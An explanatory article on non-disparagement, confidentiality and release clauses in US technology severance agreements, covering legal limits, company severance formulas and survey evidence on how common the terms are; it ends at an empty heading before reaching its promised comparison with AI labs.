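# Non-disparagement terms in technology severance agreements, and how AI labs' exit terms compare

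## What a separation agreement contains

A separation agreement, also called a severance agreement or termination agreement, is a contract in which a departing employee usually gives up legal claims against the employer and accepts other duties in return for money. Those duties often include promises not to criticise the company and not to reveal the agreement's contents. Large technology companies in the United States commonly offer these agreements when they lay people off. The terms offered to ordinary software engineers are the baseline for judging those that OpenAI and other AI labs have offered their own departing employees.

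Severance pay is money offered on departure beyond the wages and benefits already owed. Most American employers do not have to pay it. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, does not require it, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Severance Pay* treats it as a matter of agreement between employer and employee. A union contract may oblige a company to pay, as may some state and local laws, according to SHRM, the professional association for human-resources managers. Senior executives often negotiate severance when they join, while most other employees first hear of it on the day they lose their job.

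Companies pay severance chiefly to avoid lawsuits. People who have just lost their jobs may suspect that age, race or sex had something to do with it, and a discrimination suit is expensive even for an employer that wins. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, gives this as the reason for the practice in its *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. Howard Knee, an employment lawyer, told SHRM that people who receive severance pay are far less likely even to consult a lawyer about suing. Colvin (2023), in *Severance agreements just became more favorable to workers*, judged that the employee's promise not to sue is generally worth more to the employer than any other part of the agreement, including the clauses on criticism and confidentiality. The size of a severance payment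 is therefore a poor guide to how much a company values a departing employee's silence.

As with contracts generally, these promises are binding only if the company gives consideration in return, which the EEOC defines as something of value to which the person is not already entitled. A lump sum or extra weeks of salary would count, but pay for unused holiday would not, because the employee has already earned it.

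### The terms

The EEOC's specimen agreement is a letter from the company in numbered paragraphs. It gives the date the job ends and the number of weeks' pay on offer. It also contains a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue the employer over the employment or its end. The release covers claims of every kind under federal, state and local employment law, but only for events before the employee signs. An employee can still sue over something the company does later, such as giving a bad reference in retaliation for a complaint. Courts also check that the employee knew what they were signing. In one case the EEOC describes, a court enforced the release against a car-plant worker who had accepted $100,000 and had a lawyer's advice and some college training in contracts. In another, the court allowed a man with a high-school education to sue after he had signed a release that didn't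 mention discrimination.

The next term is the non-disparagement clause, a promise not to make negative statements about the company. Global Nerdy, a personal technology blog, gives a typical example in which the employee agrees not to "defame or criticize" the company's services, business, integrity or reputation, or those of its directors, officers and employees. Defaming is much narrower than criticizing, because it requires publishing a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The law firm Mintz (2015) points out in its advice on drafting these clauses that truth is a complete defence and that an opinion cannot be defamatory. Disparaging something only requires speaking negatively about it.

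The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that courts have taken "disparaging" to mean "anything that detracts or discredits", and that many have found true statements disparaging. In a Georgia case, former employees settled a dispute with their employer and promised not to make disparaging or defamatory remarks. They then told people, truthfully, that the employer was under investigation for insurance fraud and other crimes. The state's Court of Appeals upheld a judgment against them.

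If a contract doesn't define "disparagement", the parties can dispute its meaning. LegalSifter, a contract-review company, quotes a dictionary entry that includes a second, technical sense, a civil wrong that requires a false statement and a specific financial loss. A departing employee could argue for that sense. Ogletree Deakins's account suggests the argument would probably fail, particularly where the contract uses "disparage" alongside "defame", because courts then tend to assume that the parties meant two different things. Drafters can reduce this uncertainty, and Mintz recommends wording broad enough to cover both facts and opinions.

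Confidentiality is separate from non-disparagement. An engineer who tells a journalist about an impressive unreleased product has disparaged nobody but has disclosed company information. Employees normally promise not to do this in a confidentiality agreement signed in their first week, which still applies after they leave, whether or not they sign anything on the way out. At young companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper, an employee's continuing duties usually sit in the offer letter and in an invention assignment agreement, which gives the company the rights to what its staff invent. The separation agreement then typically contains a reaffirmation, a paragraph in which the leaver acknowledges that these duties still apply. A lawyer quoted by SHRM recommends the paragraph as a reminder, and adds that a company without such promises on file can put them in the separation agreement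 instead. Someone who turns down the severance pay must therefore still protect the company's secrets. They normally keep the right to sue, and also the freedom to criticise the company unless their hiring papers already contained a non-disparagement clause.

Under an agreement-confidentiality clause, the employee promises not to disclose the contract's terms, or sometimes even its existence. McLaren Macomb, a hospital in Michigan, used both a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause in 2020, and Farella Braun + Martel's *Employers Should Review Common Severance Agreement Terms Due to New NLRB Decision* reproduces them in full. The confidentiality clause barred the employee from disclosing the terms "to any third person", except a spouse, legal or tax advisers, and a court or agency that compelled an answer. The non-disparagement clause barred statements to the hospital's staff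 or the public that might "disparage or harm the image" of the hospital.

A former employee can easily break one of these promises while keeping the other. Writing that the severance was generous breaches the agreement-confidentiality clause without disparaging the company. Calling the chief executive incompetent would breach the non-disparagement clause, even though it reveals nothing about the contract. If the confidentiality clause also covers the agreement's existence, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee who stays silent has no criticism to make or has promised not to make any.

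The hospital's non-disparagement clause was one-way, binding only the employee. In a mutual clause, each side promises not to disparage the other. In *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (Leonhardt, 2023), Amy Spurling, chief executive of a company that sells software to personnel departments, says that employees should ask for mutual terms and that the request is reasonable. But Ogletree Deakins warns that a mutual clause could make a company liable for remarks by employees who have never heard of the agreement. The firm says that many employers would rather drop the clause than make it mutual. Others limit their side of the promise to named executives, or promise only to instruct certain people not to disparage the employee.

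An employer that promises to restrain its people from disparaging a former employee may find that it has bound itself as well. The Meyer Foundation, a charity, made such a promise to an employee named Wright. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law-firm articles, less than a month after Wright's dismissal the executive responsible for it told the head of another organisation that Wright was "toxic". A district court threw out Wright's claim for breach of contract, but a federal appeals court revived it in May 2023, as the law firm Pillsbury reports.

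The remaining terms are less contentious. The employee returns the company's property, including the laptop, keys, files and any copies of those files. A former employee who later wants to prove something may therefore no longer have the documents. Some agreements have an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and usually means the hearing isn't public.

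The remedies terms set out what happens if someone breaks the agreement. A company that sues over a disparaging remark must normally prove how much money the remark lost it, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins concedes is hard. Drafters avoid this problem with liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract for each breach. If the sum is too high, a court may treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The company can instead seek an injunction, a court order to stop the disparagement. Some agreements also excuse the company from any payments it has not yet made. Some make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so an employer that proves the remark but not the damage may have to pay the former employee's fees.

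The last part is the savings clause, which states that the agreement does not limit certain legal rights. These clauses vary in scope. The one in Global Nerdy's specimen exempts truthful statements "required by applicable law, regulation, or legal process", which protects a witness under subpoena but not someone who voluntarily reports a problem. California prescribes broader wording, under which nothing in the agreement prevents the employee from "discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace". A vague savings clause may also fail to make an otherwise unlawful term lawful, as a labour-law judge found in a case described in Buchalter's *Detrex Corp* (2026).

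### Legal limits

Employees keep some rights whatever a separation agreement says. According to the EEOC, an employee who has released every claim can still file a discrimination charge with the agency and testify in its investigations, without first returning the severance pay. The release can, however, stop them from collecting money as a result. Under California Government Code *§ 12964.5*, a separation agreement may not prevent a departing employee from disclosing harassment, discrimination or any other conduct at work that they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful, but it may protect trade secrets and keep the payment amount confidential. Fortune (2024) named New Jersey and Rhode Island as states that had limited such clauses or were considering it. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. It covers most private-sector staff, but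 Farella Braun + Martel note that it exempts independent contractors and most supervisors. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, ruled in 2023 that merely offering covered staff agreements that broadly restrict their speech is unlawful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) describes that ruling as binding until the board itself overrules it.

### Four invented cases

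Suppose an engineer in California who supervises nobody has signed a separation agreement with a one-way non-disparagement clause and California's savings sentence. The agreement also requires her to keep its terms confidential from everyone except her spouse and professional advisers, and it reaffirms the confidentiality agreement she signed when she was hired.

A former employee who signed the agreement writes a public post under her own name, saying that the company's app is badly built and that managers ignored the engineers who warned them. Everything she says is true, which would defeat a defamation suit but is no defence under the non-disparagement clause. If she supports the post with internal test results, she also risks breaching the confidentiality agreement she signed when she was hired, a risk she would have run even if she had signed nothing on leaving. The savings sentence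 would have protected a post about sexual harassment by a manager, and federal labour law might have protected a complaint about on-call hours made in support of her former colleagues. The clause covers her criticism of the app because bad software is not in itself unlawful and is not obviously a working condition.

Next she leaves an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and calls the leadership arrogant. Fortune notes that many people tell their side this way. "Arrogant" is an opinion and so cannot be defamatory, but it is plainly disparaging, so the same clause applies as before. Anonymity makes the company less likely to identify her but does not change what she promised. If the review also gives the number of weeks' pay she received, it falls under the agreement-confidentiality clause too.

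Suppose a laid-off employee tells a former colleague, laid off the same week, how much severance she received. She has criticised nothing and revealed no trade secret, so the only clause she might have breached is the one that keeps the agreement confidential. It is unclear whether that clause binds her here. California lets an employer keep the amount secret, as the California Civil Rights Department's *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022) confirms, but comparing pay with a co-worker is among the main activities that federal labour law protects. CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026) reports that a judge struck down a radiology practice's ban on disclosing the agreement or the payment "to anyone". Kenneth Jenero, an employment lawyer quoted by Colvin, sees no reason why a narrower clause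 that hides only the financial terms should fail.

Finally, she reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, that the company has misled its investors, and she encloses internal documents. Read literally, her agreement prohibits this on two counts, since the report criticizes the company and the documents are confidential. Her savings sentence probably covers the report, though it refers to unlawful acts "in the workplace" and a lawyer could dispute whether it applies. She does not need to rely on it, because a 2011 SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a potential whistleblower, including through a confidentiality agreement, as a lawyer explains in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating Employment and Separation Agreements* (2025). The SEC has enforced the rule against separation agreements themselves. JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent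 SEC Enforcement Actions* lists a 2016 case against SandRidge Energy, whose standard form barred former employees from voluntarily cooperating with government agencies.

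## How severance pay is tied to signing

Before any of those four cases could arise, the engineer had to decide whether to sign. She would receive the severance pay only if she signed; otherwise, she would leave with just what the company already owed her. How hard that decision is depends largely on how much of the money is severance and how much she is owed either way.

### What the company owes anyway

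A company must pay a departing employee's wages up to the last day of work, whether or not the employee signs anything. It must also pay for unused holiday where its own policy or state law requires it, as in California. Employees normally keep their vested equity, meaning shares or similar interests they have already earned under the grant's schedule, which is why OpenAI drew so much criticism in 2024 for using it to obtain signatures. Unvested shares normally lapse.

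Workers who lose their jobs in a large layoff often receive pay for a notice period in addition to severance. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires companies with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a company that gives less may owe pay and benefits for the missing days. Many technology companies tell people to stop work at once but keep them on the payroll until the notice period ends. Microsoft gave 60 days' notice along with severance pay when it cut 10,000 jobs in 2023, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Some states have their own versions of the law, and New Jersey's can require severance pay as well as notice.

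Employees also keep some rights after they sign. The EEOC advises them to check that an agreement does not ask them to give up unemployment benefits, workers' compensation, claims under the federal wage law, vested pension benefits, or their right under a law known as COBRA to stay on the employer's health plan for a time. Former employees usually pay the full premium for that coverage.

Besides severance pay, the benefits a company can make conditional often include some months of company-paid health insurance and extra time for shares to vest. An employer could provide these without asking for anything in return. SHRM's *Designing and Administering Severance Pay Plans* treats requiring a signed release before payment as one of the choices an employer makes when it sets up a plan.

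### Why the offer must include something new

A company cannot secure an employee's silence in exchange for wages, holiday pay or contractual payments that it already owes, because such money is not consideration. The EEOC explains that most courts, when deciding whether a release is valid, consider whether the payment exceeded what the employee was already due "by law or contract". A company that had promised all its staff 16 weeks' severance without conditions could hardly offer the same 16 weeks again in exchange for a signature. It can avoid this problem by making severance conditional on signing in its policy from the start.

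Courts do not usually ask whether the severance amount was fair. One payment can support every promise in the agreement, so the employer does not have to pay a separate amount for the non-disparagement promise. The employer also does not have to pay a 55-year-old more than a 30-year-old, even though only the older employee gives up claims under the federal age-discrimination law.

### What companies pay

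Most large technology companies calculate severance pay from length of service, sometimes adjusted for seniority. The results vary a good deal.

The most generous recent offer came from Canva, an Australian design-software company, which in November 2026 announced a restructuring that affected 1,271 employees. Lin (2026), in *‘A master-class in how to handle layoffs’*, reported that those who leave will get at least six months' salary wherever they live, and a year of health cover in countries where Canva already provides it. The six months' salary includes any payment that local law requires, so where redundancy pay is compulsory, Canva already owes part of the money and that part could not count as consideration.

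Stan (2026), in *Microsoft buyouts*, reported that Microsoft offered voluntary exits to about 60,000 employees in four countries in October 2026, on its standard severance terms. Its July layoffs, which eliminated about 4,800 jobs, show how the company calculates severance pay. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay*, reported that most US staff would receive between 60 days' and 39 weeks' base pay. Employees at internal level 64 and below earned one week's pay for every six months of service, and those at levels 65 to 67 earned two weeks' pay. Microsoft also offered six months of paid health insurance and let shares continue to vest for six or twelve months.

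The 39-week maximum is a poor guide to what a typical engineer got. Someone at level 64 would need nineteen and a half years at Microsoft to reach it, and would get 12 weeks after six years. Under the formula that The American Bazaar gives for Microsoft's earlier layoffs (12 weeks plus two for each year of service), the same person would have received 24 weeks. Tilo's account does not make clear whether the 60 days on the payroll count towards the total or are added to it. If they are added, the gap is much smaller.

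Oracle was less generous. *Oracle workers lose jobs as severance package comes into focus* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company offered laid-off US staff four weeks' pay plus one week for each year of service. Oracle's standard policy had previously capped severance at 26 weeks, the same length as Canva's minimum. The latest documents reportedly gave no maximum.

Meta's severance formula is 16 weeks plus two for every year of continuous employment, according to Tilo. The company announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce (Fortune, 2026). When Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a public memo that US staff would get 16 weeks' salary plus two for every additional year, as well as at least 60 days' paid notice. Amazon promised severance pay and health benefits when it announced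 about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, but it gave no formula.

| Company and date | Weeks of base pay | After six years | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 2026 | 4, plus 1 per year | 10 | Required, according to Oracle's email to staff |
| Salesforce, standard plan reported September 2026 | 9 or 13 depending on role, plus 3 per year, up to 30 | 27 or 30 | Tilo does not mention one |
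| Microsoft, July 2026, levels 65–67 | 2 per six months, up to 39 | 24 | Tilo does not mention one |
| Microsoft, July 2026, level 64 and below | 1 per six months, up to 39 | 12 | Tilo does not mention one |
| Meta, reported July 2026 | 16, plus 2 per year | 28 | Tilo does not mention one |
| Google, January 2023 | 16, plus 2 per additional year | 26 or 28, depending on how Google counts the first year | Pichai's memo does not mention one |

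For comparison, Lin cites a 2024 technology industry average of 11.2 weeks from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Meta and Google are well above that, and Oracle is slightly below it for someone with six years' service.

Oracle's email is the clearest evidence that payment depended on a signature. It said staff would be eligible for severance "after signing your termination paperwork". Microsoft also required a signature for its first voluntary retirement programme, in May 2026. The programme offered longer-serving employees between eight and 39 weeks' pay, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*. A timetable in *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Program* (2026), by the financial-advice firm Avier Advisors, lists 22 June as the deadline for signing a "Separation Agreement and Release".

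Meta required a signature in 2022, and the other companies may have too. Reporters who cover layoffs tend to write about the amount and leave out the paperwork, so readers can't tell from a news report about the size of a package whether a company required a signature or what the employee promised by signing.

### An illustration

Suppose an engineer earning $200,000 a year loses her job after six years at a company whose severance pay is 16 weeks' salary plus two weeks' for each year of service. She would receive 28 weeks' salary, or about $107,700 before tax.

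Suppose also that she has three weeks of unused holiday, which her state requires the company to pay out, and the company keeps her on the payroll for a 60-day notice period. The holiday is worth about $11,500 and the notice period about $32,900. She keeps her vested shares and receives this $44,400 whether or not she signs. If she signs, the cash total rises to about $152,100.

If she refused, she would therefore lose $107,700, plus any health cover and extra vesting in the offer. At Oracle's rate of ten weeks, she would lose about $38,500. She would keep her right to sue and, usually, her freedom to criticise the company. An engineer with a strong discrimination claim might reasonably value the right to sue more than the severance, but one with no claim would be giving up more than half a year's salary for the freedom to criticise.

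### Time to decide

Federal law guarantees time to consider a severance offer only to workers aged 40 or over. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, their release of age-discrimination claims is valid only if the employer gives them at least 21 days to consider the offer and advises them in writing to consult a lawyer. If the employer makes the offer to two or more people in a layoff or buyout programme, the minimum rises to 45 days. The employer must then also disclose the job titles and ages of the people it selected and those it did not, so that employees can judge whether it singled out older staff.

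Employees can freely choose to sign before the consideration period ends. The EEOC says the employer must not hurry them by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms to those who sign early. After signing, employees have seven days to change their minds, which neither side can shorten or waive. In the EEOC's sample letter for group layoffs, the agreement takes effect on the eighth day and the company pays within five business days after that.

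Microsoft's retirement programme is an example of how a company can schedule these periods. Applicants' age and years of service had to add up to at least 70, so almost all of them must have been over 40. Microsoft released the details on 7 May, gave staff until 8 June to apply and until 22 June to sign, and let them withdraw until 29 June. The signing deadline was 46 days after the details were released, one day more than the federal minimum, but employees may not have had the agreement itself from the first day.

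If a company gives a 50-year-old only ten days to consider the agreement, her release of age claims is invalid. She can sue for age discrimination without first returning the severance money, though a court may deduct it from any award. But the federal act does not by itself cancel her other promises, including a promise not to criticise the company. Employees under 40, who include many software engineers, have no fixed period under federal law. For them, most courts treat the time allowed as one factor in deciding whether they released discrimination claims knowingly and voluntarily.

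New York may soon extend similar protection to employees of any age. In June 2026 its legislature passed the No Severance Ultimatums Act, which would cover departure agreements that include a release of claims. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Legislature Passes "No Severance Ultimatums Act"* (2026), employers would have to tell people that they may consult a lawyer, have at least 21 days to review the agreement and can revoke it within seven days of signing. As under the federal act, employees could freely choose to sign early. New York already requires the same review and revocation periods for some agreements that settle harassment, discrimination or retaliation claims and keep the facts confidential.

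An agreement that broke New York's new rules would be void. This penalty is heavier than the federal one, since it would seem to remove the non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses along with the release. An employer that rushed someone into signing could therefore be unable to enforce either clause.

At last report, on 2 November 2026, the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026). Littler's *New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements* (2026) expected the legislature to send it to her before the end of the year. Seyfarth (2026) was less sure that it would ever reach her and warned that the uncertainty could last until the end of December. If she signs the bill, it takes effect immediately, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Legislature Advances Proposed No Severance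 Ultimatums Act* (2026).

### A worker who signed and then sued

A ruling of 1 December 2026 shows how much weight a court may give to time to decide and access to legal advice. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, dismissed Rockwell Malave, an engagement manager in New Jersey, in September 2023. Two days later it emailed him an agreement offering four weeks' pay in exchange for releasing his claims and taking any dispute to private arbitration. Santiago (2026), in *TCS worker signed the severance deal, sued anyway*, reports that the email gave him 21 days to decide and told him he was free to consult a lawyer. He signed within a week and initialled every page.

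By November, Malave had filed a class action arguing that Tata owed him and others notice and severance pay under New Jersey's WARN law. According to Midpage's *Malave v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025), Tata produced the signed agreement during the litigation and asked the court to send the case to arbitration. The district judge refused because the arbitration clause did not state clearly enough that Malave was giving up his right to go to court.

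The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, reversed that decision. It pointed to the clause's plain heading and its reference to "binding arbitration". It also considered that Tata had offered a voluntary package to a professional, who had three weeks to read it and an open invitation to get advice.

The appeals court decided only that an arbitrator should hear Malave's claim for severance pay, so he has not lost it. The arbitrator may also have to address consideration, because Tata's four weeks may have given Malave little or nothing new if New Jersey law already entitled him to severance. The case did not concern a non-disparagement clause, but an employer trying to enforce one could cite the same circumstances as evidence that the employee agreed to it freely.

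### Is signing a free exchange?

Employers can defend the whole arrangement with a simple argument:

1. The company owed no severance pay, so its offer gave the employee an option she did not have before.
2. She had time to read the agreement and take advice.
3. The payment reflects the value of what she promised, including her silence.

If all three are true, she sold something that was hers to sell and has little ground to complain when the company enforces the agreement.

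The first premise is usually legally correct. Critics answer that the offer arrives just as the company has stopped the employee's salary and, often, her health insurance, so someone with rent to pay and a sick child may not feel that she has an option. The EEOC describes a woman who signed a release in return for ten weeks' pay and later tried to sue. She was her family's source of income and her grandchildren's guardian, and she argued that the company had given her an ultimatum. The court held that her financial difficulties did not amount to duress.

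Employers can add that the offer leaves her better off than she would be without it, and that some of them would pay less or nothing if the law stopped them from attaching conditions. That worry is reasonable, because companies already adjust severance. Lin cites an October 2026 survey by LHH, a recruitment and outplacement company, in which 56% of US employers reported improving their severance terms within the last two years. LHH's survey before that had put the figure at 76%. Still, a condition isn't necessarily fair just because the conditional offer is better than no offer.

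An engineer on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. This puts her under great pressure, but most of it comes from losing the job, and a lump sum does not extend the deadline. The objection to tying severance to signing is much stronger if signing would keep her employed for longer, because the company would then be offering her time in the country in exchange for her silence.

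The waiting periods and the Tata ruling support the second premise, at least for people who get three weeks or more. But having time to read a contract doesn't give employees the power to change it. The EEOC says the terms in group programmes "typically are non-negotiable". A lawyer can explain the non-disparagement clause to one of 8,000 laid-off employees but probably cannot get it removed. Employers reply that they cannot hold thousands of separate negotiations, and that uniform terms protect people who bargain badly. Both points are fair, but they are better reasons for standard pay than for a standard non-disparagement clause.

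About 96% of the employees who received Meta's 2022 agreement signed it. This does not show why they signed, because the rate would likely be high if the deal was good and also if they felt unable to refuse.

The third premise is the weakest. None of the formulas above depends on what a departing employee knows or might say. At Meta's rate, an engineer who saw managers ignore a serious safety problem gets the same 28 weeks as a colleague with equal service who saw nothing concerning. Most of the money probably pays for the release of claims, which Colvin judged the most valuable part of the agreement to employers. Ogletree Deakins says many employers would rather drop a non-disparagement clause than make it mutual, which also suggests that they don't value it very highly.

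A departing employee cannot refuse the non-disparagement term and lose only the small part of the payment that the company would spend on silence. In the illustration, she must give up all $107,700 to keep her freedom to criticise, even if she has no wish to sue and would gladly sign the release. An employer could defend offering everyone the same average price for silence, since shops don't ask each customer how much they want the goods, and paying more to people with damaging stories would look like buying them off. That defence would work if employees could accept or refuse each term separately.

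So the argument is fairly persuasive for the release of claims but much less so for the non-disparagement clause. An employer could fix most of this weakness by offering two severance amounts, one for the release alone and a higher one for the release with the clause. The difference would show how much the company valued silence, and employees could decide whether to accept the clause for that amount.

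## How common the terms are, and how anyone knows

Many people who handle layoffs say it is standard practice to include a non-disparagement term in a severance agreement without paying separately for it. Whether they are right depends partly on which group is counted: all workers, people who leave their jobs, those offered severance, or those who receive a written agreement.

Ten hypothetical technology companies together employ 10,000 people. In one year, 1,500 of them leave, 1,100 by resigning and 400 in layoffs. The companies offer severance pay to 300 of the 400. They pay 50 of the 300 without any paperwork and give the other 250 a separation agreement to sign. Of those agreements, 200 contain a non-disparagement clause.

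| Group | People in the group | Share whose agreement has the clause |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 10,000 | 2% |
| Everyone who left | 1,500 | 13% |
| Those offered severance pay | 300 | 67% |
| Those given a written agreement | 250 | 80% |

The clause can accurately be called rare or standard, depending on which of these numbers one uses. The last row matters most for judging whether a particular company's agreement was unusual, because it shows what an engineer who is given a severance agreement is likely to find in it.

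The row for everyone who left matters if a company also asks people who resign to sign an agreement. In the example, none of the 1,100 people who resigned signed one. If all of them had signed one with the clause, the share in that row would have been 87% instead of 13%.

The answer changes again if we count companies instead of people. If all 200 agreements came from three of the ten companies, only 30% of companies would use the clause. In a real count of agreements, Meta's 7,511 from 2022 would outweigh those of many startups, even though Meta is one company. The yearly figures also leave out people who signed earlier. A clause with no end date still binds them, so ten years like this one could leave 2,000 former employees under it.

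### Surveys of workers

The most widely quoted numbers are for non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which for most employees are the confidentiality agreements they sign on joining. Fortune (2024) and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, both put the share of American workers under an NDA or something similar at 33% to 57%.

The 57% comes from *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021), which used a survey by Payscale, a company that sells pay data. Between February and August 2017, almost 67,000 people who had come to Payscale's website to find out what they could be earning answered the survey. The researchers removed contractors, people outside the study's age range, those who had left important questions blank and some others, leaving 33,637. They then weighted the answers to match the American workforce by age,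 sex, income and type of employer. About 57% said they had definitely or probably signed an NDA, and 8.5% did not know.

Payscale also surveyed employers. Of the 1,855 American firms in the final sample, 88% used NDAs with at least some staff and 71% used them with everyone. A careless writer could quote either the project's 57% figure or its 88% figure as the share of Americans under an NDA.

Both samples have weaknesses. People who look up their market salary may be more likely than others to be planning a move, and weighting by age and income does not correct for that. The surveyed firms were much larger than average. About 98% of American firms have fewer than 100 employees, compared with 53% of those in the survey. The researchers did not weight the firms to match the country, so the 88% is a better guide to larger employers than to small ones.

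NDA coverage also varies by industry. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses the same data and reports that NDAs cover 41% of workers in construction and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. A technology employee is therefore more likely than most to have one.

Balasubramanian and his co-authors mainly wanted to know which restrictions employers use together. They asked about four: NDAs, noncompetes (which bar a former employee from joining a competitor), promises not to solicit the company's clients, and promises not to recruit its staff. Employers could combine these in 16 ways, but three combinations accounted for 82% of workers. About 38% had none of the restrictions, 26% had only an NDA and 18% had all four. More than 95% of workers with a noncompete also had an NDA. Workers in technical occupations, including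 computing, were among the most likely to have all four.

Employers evidently tend to adopt these terms as a package, which plausibly includes non-disparagement clauses. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, says in the Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) that employers increasingly combine non-disparagement clauses with NDAs. Sockin and colleagues describe the two as often commingled, but neither source gives a number. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention non-disparagement agreements as another kind of restriction but exclude them because they were interested in how firms protect information and relationships.

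Even a figure from this survey would not show how common the terms are in severance agreements, because the respondents were still employed and people are offered these agreements when they leave a job. An engineer could truthfully tell Payscale in March that she had never promised not to criticise her employer, then make that promise when she was laid off in April.

The bundling research offers some evidence on whether employees get paid for such promises. Workers with all four restrictions earned about 5% less than those with only an NDA. The published version, *Employment Restrictions on Resource Transferability and Value Appropriation from Employees* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2024), links bundling to lower earnings for employees with little bargaining power. This correlation doesn't show that the restrictions lowered pay, but it is not what one would expect if workers generally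 held out for more money before accepting more restrictions. A term could therefore be very common even if employees don't willingly accept it in exchange for money.

The data are also getting old. Payscale ran both surveys in 2017, and Sockin and colleagues describe how California, New Jersey and Illinois have since restricted what employers can conceal with NDAs.

### Surveys of human-resources managers

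Managers who arrange severance are better placed than workers to describe separation agreements, and the outplacement company LHH has surveyed them for years. In 2008 it surveyed 1,072 human-resources executives in the United States, and SHRM reported that 93% of companies required a release of claims in return for severance, up from 76% in 2001. In a 2017 survey of 350 senior managers, the figure was 92%, according to the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2018).

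These numbers are the most useful for the baseline. A company that requires a release must give the employee something to sign, so most people who receive severance probably also receive a separation agreement. The numbers don't show what else the agreement contains, because the 92% would include a release with no restriction on speech as well as an agreement with a non-disparagement clause.

Surveys of how many employers offer severance seem to contradict each other. BenefitsPRO gives 97% for 2017, and LHH (2024) reported nearly 90% across 500 American and 200 Canadian organisations. *More Organizations Are Expanding Severance Benefits, Survey Finds* (Maurer, 2019) gives 44%, from a poll of 1,500 human-resources professionals by the career-services firm RiseSmart. Randstad Enterprise, a staffing company, gives 20% for American employers.

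The wording of the questions explains much of this. The two high figures are for employers that offer severance to at least one employee, and the two low ones are for employers that offer it to all employees. A company that offers severance only to executives would count toward only the high figures. The wording doesn't explain the difference between 44% and 20%, which may come from the samples.

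LHH and RiseSmart both sell services to companies that are laying people off, and the managers who answer their surveys may work for employers with unusually well-organised severance programmes. LHH's latest study, *4 big trends in severance and separation benefits (2027 data)* (2026), covers only organisations with at least 500 employees, so it is more useful for a comparison with Microsoft or Google than with a startup. Such surveys also usually count each company once, whether it has 600 employees or 60,000.

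Many companies have no written severance policy that a researcher could request. In the 2017 survey, 55% of companies had a formal policy, down from 65% in 2011. Terms can also vary from one person to the next because of negotiation. In 2008, 87% of employers said negotiation played a part in severance for corporate officers, compared with 31% for professional staff.

### Executives' contracts

American public companies must disclose their chief executives' employment contracts to the SEC, and anyone can read the filings, so researchers can study the terms without relying on anyone's memory. In *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants*, Bishara, Martin and Thomas (2015) recorded the terms of 874 such contracts, dated from 1996 to 2010, from a random sample of 500 companies. About 80% contained a noncompete, and 87% barred the executive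 from disclosing confidential information.

The researchers also found that a company that had put a noncompete in one chief executive's contract was much more likely to put one in the next. They suggest that lawyers may mark up the previous document. A non-disparagement clause could spread through a company's severance forms in the same way, without anyone deciding each time that it was needed. The researchers found noncompetes in the contracts of about 65% of California companies, although the state's courts do not enforce them, so even an exact count of a term would not show how often it is enforceable.

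*2026 Study of CEO Employment Agreements* (Kalfen, 2026), written for the pay consultancy Meridian, provides the only figure specific to non-disparagement. It reviewed 95 chief executives' agreements at large American companies in the S&P 500. About 60 of the agreements (63%) had a non-disparagement clause, and 85% of those clauses lasted indefinitely. Non-disclosure terms were more common, at 94%.

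Only 107 of the 500 companies, or 21%, had an employment agreement with their chief executive. The clause appeared in 60 agreements, which is 63% of those Kalfen reviewed but covers only 12% of the companies in the index.

The other chief executives may still be barred from criticising their companies. Many large employers have replaced individual contracts with a general severance plan for executives. *2024 Study of Executive Severance Arrangements* (Kalfen, 2024) found that 75% of S&P 500 companies had a severance plan or contract covering the chief executive. The payments often depend on restrictions that may include non-disparagement, but the study does not give a percentage for that clause. Most of the employment agreements in the 2026 study also required the executive to sign a release on leaving, which could add a non-disparagement promise missing from the original contract. The share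 of chief executives who eventually make the promise is therefore probably higher than the 63% found among those with contracts.

It is hard to say what this implies for engineers. Chief executives have lawyers and can refuse terms, so Bishara and colleagues suggest that executives' contracts may understate the restrictions on other employees. But chief executives also know more damaging things than most engineers do, and newspapers are more interested in hearing them, so boards have more reason to want a non-disparagement clause. The filings don't show which effect is stronger.

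For technology companies' severance agreements, there is no published figure for how often the clause appears.

### What practitioners say

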